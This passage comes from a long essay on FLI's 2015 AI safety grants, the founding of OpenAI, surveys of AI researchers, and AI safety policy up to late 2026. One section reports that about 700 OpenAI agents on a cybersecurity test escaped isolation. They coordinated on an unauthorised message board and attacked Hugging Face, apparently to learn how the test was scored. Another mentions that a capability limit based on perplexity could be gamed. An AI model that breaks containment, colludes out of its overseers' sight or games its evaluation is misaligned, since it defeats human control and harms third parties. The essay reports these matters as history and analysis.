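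Daniel Dewey, by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably wouldn't have happened without FLI. These 13 make up about a third of the 37 projects.

Open Philanthropy was less positive about the other grants. It would probably not have funded the six policy and strategy projects, and thought it somewhat likely that at least some of them would have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They were somewhat likely to have done similar work without the money. Two more went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and its summer programme for students. Open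 Philanthropy considered both valuable and had since funded them itself. At least eight projects fell into none of these groups.

Dewey was not a detached judge, since he had helped write the research priorities document and run the competition. FLI staff also reviewed the assessment before publication. Dewey said he had little confidence in his ratings because Open Philanthropy hadn't examined the projects in depth.

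The effect of Open Philanthropy's own $1.186 million was just as hard to judge. About eight projects had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Six had since gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. But FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other grants. Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, believed taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

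FLI may also have influenced other funders. An official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell pushed for wording similar to FLI's in one of the NSF's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected a connection with a DARPA programme on AI systems that explain themselves, but had no specific evidence of one. The evidence of influence on the NSF is stronger, but it relates more to the letter than to the grants.

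Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before. This is hard to rule out from FLI's list of publications. One of Russell's papers on the list improves a search method so that artificial agents can plan further ahead. That makes an agent more capable, but FLI's description doesn't explain how it makes one safer. The small grants may have added to the problem, because a laboratory is unlikely to change direction for so little money. Many projects cost around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than the cost of one graduate student.

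### The second round and the rest of the $10 million

FLI ran a second competition in 2018, this time on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the wide range of tasks people can. According to FLI's *2018 Making a Difference Annual Report*, 181 teams asked for a total of $47 million. Ten won grants, totaling $2,000,036. About one applicant in 18 succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015.

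Conn (2018) confirmed in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that both rounds drew on Musk's original pledge. If all of Open Philanthropy's money went into the listed awards, Musk's money paid for about $5.5 million of the first round and $7.5 million across both. That leaves about $2.5 million of his $10 million, or $2 million if FLI used its whole first-round budget. In 2015 FLI planned to spend $4 million on the most promising areas after the first round, and the 2018 grants account for half of that. Some of the remainder may have gone to peer review and workshops, which FLI also paid for.

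Musk is no longer FLI's main source of money. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who gave a large donation in 2021, as by far its largest donor. FLI spent about $17 million in 2024, roughly half of it on grants to other organisations, so it granted more in that year than in the whole first round.

### What became of the grantees

The Future of Humanity Institute, which received the largest award, closed on 16 April 2024, nearly nine years later. The institute wrote in its closing statement that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and later decided not to renew its remaining contracts. Because the closure came so long after the award and followed a dispute with the faculty, it is weak evidence of whether FLI's money was well spent.

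The work the grant supported is better evidence. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind published a method for training a system so that interruptions don't teach it to avoid being switched off. FHI's influence also outlasted the institute itself. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI, became independent. FLI had given $276,000 to the centre's forerunner in 2018.

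This area also received money from outside FLI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced in December 2015 that the Leverhulme Foundation had given Cambridge just over $15 million for a ten-year centre on the future of intelligence, which CSER had proposed. The grant was more than twice the size of FLI's entire first round.

Smaller grants paid for modest amounts of work. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310 from FLI, with a small amount from FHI, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. AI Impacts later became known for its surveys of AI researchers, but FLI had paid for only about a year of its work.

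The grant's influence on Christiano's later work is especially easy to overstate, because he did that work at OpenAI with far greater resources than a $50,000 student grant. He joined OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan 2021). Christiano's *Publications* lists papers from 2019 and 2020, written with Amodei and others, on training language models with human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its predictions to train the first. The method resembles counterfactual oversight, since predictions stand in for a person most of the time, and it became a standard way to train chatbots.

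One of his co-authors on the 2020 paper, Long Ouyang, had also won an FLI grant to work on programs that understand what their users mean. Ouyang's example was a user who asks for a word that starts with the letter "a" and gets back "a".

Owain Evans used his 2015 grant to study how a machine could learn people's preferences from imperfect behaviour. For example, someone who takes a slow route to work may not know a faster one, so a machine shouldn't conclude that she prefers the slow route. One of the papers FLI credits to this grant appeared in December 2015, about three months after most projects began, so Evans had probably started it earlier. FLI gave him another $225,000 in 2018. By 2025 he was studying language models of a kind that didn't exist when he won his first grant. That year he and his colleagues found that training such a model to write insecure code could also make it give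 malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Percy Liang, who now leads a Stanford centre that evaluates language models, received $255,160 to make AI systems recognise their own failures. He and his student Jacob Steinhardt used the grant to develop a way of estimating a system's error rate without knowing the right answers. Steinhardt received a separate $88,050 for a summer programme for gifted high-school students. In 2024 Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems.

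## What later events showed, December 2015 to December 2026

On 11 December 2015, twenty days before FLI published its review, Musk and a group of entrepreneurs and researchers launched OpenAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory. Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, reported that they would spend up to $1 billion on non-commercial research, starting slowly, and share the research widely. The full $1 billion would be a hundred times Musk's gift to FLI.

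Conn did not mention the launch, although she named Musk as FLI's donor and listed Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research director, as a speaker at an FLI dinner that June. She probably left it out because she was recounting FLI's own work. FLI's staff didn't regard OpenAI as bad news, and on FLI's podcast a year later, Mallah welcomed OpenAI's "useful papers and resources" as part of the mainstreaming of AI safety. Others came to see the launch as a disaster and the most important event of 2015.

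### OpenAI and the race

Yudkowsky made the charge most forcefully. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by destroying a "nascent spirit of cooperation". In a 2023 podcast interview he said he had hoped Musk's presence at FLI's conference meant that powerful people were finally taking notice, but "what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI".

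Yudkowsky argues that Musk was solving the wrong problem. Musk feared that a small elite would control advanced AI, so he wanted to spread it widely. But Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to control it, in which case spreading it only increases the number of people who can cause a catastrophe. Even a careful developer's work becomes dangerous if someone else can copy it and remove the limits.

Emails released in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show the founders' thinking. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

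In June, Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He was also preparing a letter about regulation, but proposed holding it back until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

The founders defended OpenAI by arguing that a nonprofit would counterbalance Google. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped it would enter the field as "a neutral group" and make the conversation about humanity winning, whichever company came first. In answers he drafted for Wired in March 2016, he argued that if many AI agents had similar abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This assumes that the agents' owners can control them, which Yudkowsky disputes.

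The founders didn't sound neutral in private. On the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff. Musk told the staff they were "outmanned and outgunned" but would prevail if OpenAI recruited well. Two months later, he wrote that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

Sutskever and Musk also accepted part of the argument against openness. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything could make AI more dangerous. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied "Yup".

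The emails therefore support half of Yudkowsky's charge, that the founders set out to compete with DeepMind. They are much weaker evidence that there was any cooperation to destroy. Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk thought an announcement of $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. One researcher OpenAI wanted to hire was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google. FLI's open letter had committed none of these companies to anything. Without OpenAI, the race might have started later or with fewer entrants, but nobody can say how much later.

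The conference seems to have played a small role in the laboratory's founding. Musk and Sutskever were in Puerto Rico, but Altman, who proposed the laboratory, is not among the people named in the group photograph. In their 2015 emails, the founders give Google as their reason for acting and don't mention the conference.

People worried about AI had already helped one competitor, DeepMind, get started. According to World Trade Scanner's *Ego, Fear and Money*, a repost of a New York Times article, Yudkowsky got DeepMind's founders speaking slots at his annual conference, which Peter Thiel funded. Thiel later invested in DeepMind. If publicising the danger tends to attract people who want to build the technology themselves, others had run that risk before FLI.

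OpenAI did not remain a pure nonprofit for long. OpenAI (2024) put Musk's donations at less than $45 million and other donors' at more than $90 million, well short of the announced $1 billion. In a timeline published that December, OpenAI (2024) said it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. It said Musk agreed that summer to a for-profit company, then demanded majority ownership and absolute control, which the other founders refused. OpenAI published this while defending itself against Musk, but if the dates are right, the founders decided within two years that a nonprofit could not keep up with Google.

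The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that the trial in Musk's suit against OpenAI began in Oakland on 28 April 2026. Musk claimed that he had given $38 million for a nonprofit to develop safe AI. Altman denied promising that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. When Musk told the jury that AI could kill everyone, the judge called a break and told him not to talk about extinction again. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whose account was right.

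Several people from FLI's early circle later became competitors. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) credits Musk with a key role in recruiting Sutskever to OpenAI. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) describes Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity, and as each hurrying to build a superintelligence to prevent that. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei, who had reviewed FLI's grant proposals, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

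They may still have believed in the danger. A founder who thinks that superintelligence is coming anyway, and that rivals will handle it badly, has a reason to join the race. Altman made this argument in his first email to Musk, and every competitor can make it at the same time.

### What AI researchers thought

Surveys are a better test than a few founders' careers of whether AI safety went mainstream. For the earliest useful one, in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents were therefore part of the field that FLI said had changed.

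They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it already did. They defined this as any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, including formal verification, policy work and research on existential risk. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated nearly all the questions, and a larger survey followed in 2023.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Wanted more safety research |
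|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

In 2016 about half the respondents already thought society should do more AI safety research. The rise since then is larger than it looks, because the question compares the ideal amount of research with the current amount, and safety research grew a great deal between 2016 and 2022. The increase also came before ChatGPT, which was released three months after AI Impacts finished its survey in August 2022. The low response rates are a weakness, since people who care about the subject may be more likely to reply.

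Alignment had less support. In 2016 the respondents also read an argument by Russell that a very capable machine with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous. Only 39% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. By 2023, 54% rated it that important, but respondents still didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

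Newer surveys help explain the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the tendency Omohundro described in 2007. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. This may be because learning about the arguments made people worry, or because people who were already worried looked for them.

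In another recent survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. This is consistent with the 70% figure, because a researcher can want more work on a danger without ranking it first.

Politicians were slower to take up AI safety. In May 2026, more than ten years after Conn's review, the Center for AI Safety announced that the subject had entered the "political mainstream". Its evidence included talks between the American and Chinese leaders and a letter in which over 60 allies of President Trump called for the government to vet AI models before release.

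### From research to prohibition

FLI gradually stopped relying on research. In January 2017 it held a second conference, at Asilomar, California, and published 23 principles that at least 90% of participants had supported. One was that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Musk, Hassabis and Sutskever endorsed the principles, which had no means of enforcement.

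In March 2023 an open letter from FLI called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. More than 30,000 people signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Two months later the three heads signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which did not ask laboratories to stop any work.

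Musk signed the pause letter and announced xAI that July. Signing even a demanding request can require little of someone who has little to pause. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the pause was too short, since making superhuman AI safe could take decades. He wrote in Time, "We are not going to bridge that gap in six months."

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, went further by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Six weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that many AI companies were still explicitly pursuing superintelligence. Tegmark told the magazine that these companies had no plan for managing it safely.

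For the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade for "existential safety" was a C−, a slight improvement on December 2025, when every company assessed received a D or an F in that category.

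The grades are the reviewers' opinions. The reviewers chose their own weights, and FLI keeps their individual marks confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that FLI campaigns on these risks and that several reviewers, including Russell, share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify.

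One finding depends less on the reviewers' outlook because it concerns published promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. All four have since weakened or dropped the pledge, and some made it conditional on what competitors do. Tegmark had described this bad equilibrium in his Edge essay.

His own mood has changed accordingly. In the December 2016 podcast he spoke of "positive momentum" and hoped that people would remember AI scientists for improving the world, "rather than the ones who just brought on the AI arms race". In July 2026 he said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". He was judging the companies rather than the events of 2015, but he plainly no longer thought that wisdom was catching up. He was encouraged, though, that five of the nine companies had answered FLI's questionnaire,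 when at first hardly any had been interested. He told Axios, "It shows that they care."

### Control and oversight in 2026

That same month, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by a contractor from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

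The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted several days. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

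The 2015 research agenda had anticipated both parts of this failure, the pursuit of a score and the need for secure "containers". Eleven years later, a container failed at OpenAI, one of the best-funded laboratories in the world. The incident is also evidence that outside scrutiny is possible, because OpenAI gave METR access and METR published its findings.

OpenAI extended that access in the autumn. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four outside organisations whose staff would examine OpenAI's safety work from inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Steinhardt's laboratory, Transluce. The organisations can publish their own findings, but OpenAI sets the scope with them, can remove confidential information and can ask for delays.

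NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it broke the promise but welcomed it because the partners were credible and OpenAI had acted voluntarily. He added that Altman had made the promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic. Competition can evidently push companies towards safety as well as away from it, at least when little sacrifice is required.

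Altman and Brockman made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November. The Next Web reported that they wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is a considerable change from 2015, when Altman started from the premise that nobody could stop AI, but the proposal still depends on his competitors agreeing.

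It also depends on measuring ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more powerful in other ways.

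### The letter on autonomous weapons

FLI had asked for a prohibition once before, in July 2015, when Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, presented an open letter at the field's main international conference, held in Buenos Aires. The letter called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover armed drones that search for and kill people by themselves, but not remotely piloted drones, because a person chooses their targets.

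According to Conn, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people had signed the letter by December. The researchers included Hassabis, LeCun and six past presidents of AAAI. The letter was far more specific than the one from January, so the researchers' signatures are better evidence of what they believed. But signing required little of most researchers, because the letter asked governments to act.

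Tegmark said in the 2016 podcast that the United Nations had just decided to start negotiations on a possible ban. In fact, governments had agreed to set up a group of experts to discuss the subject, and the discussions went on for another decade.

According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to prohibit military applications and gradually reversed those policies from 2024. "Boy oh boy has that changed," Tegmark told Axios. Most military uses of AI do not involve autonomous weapons, and Anthropic still restricts the use of its models for such weapons.

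On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat reported that the governments' experts have two years to produce a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.
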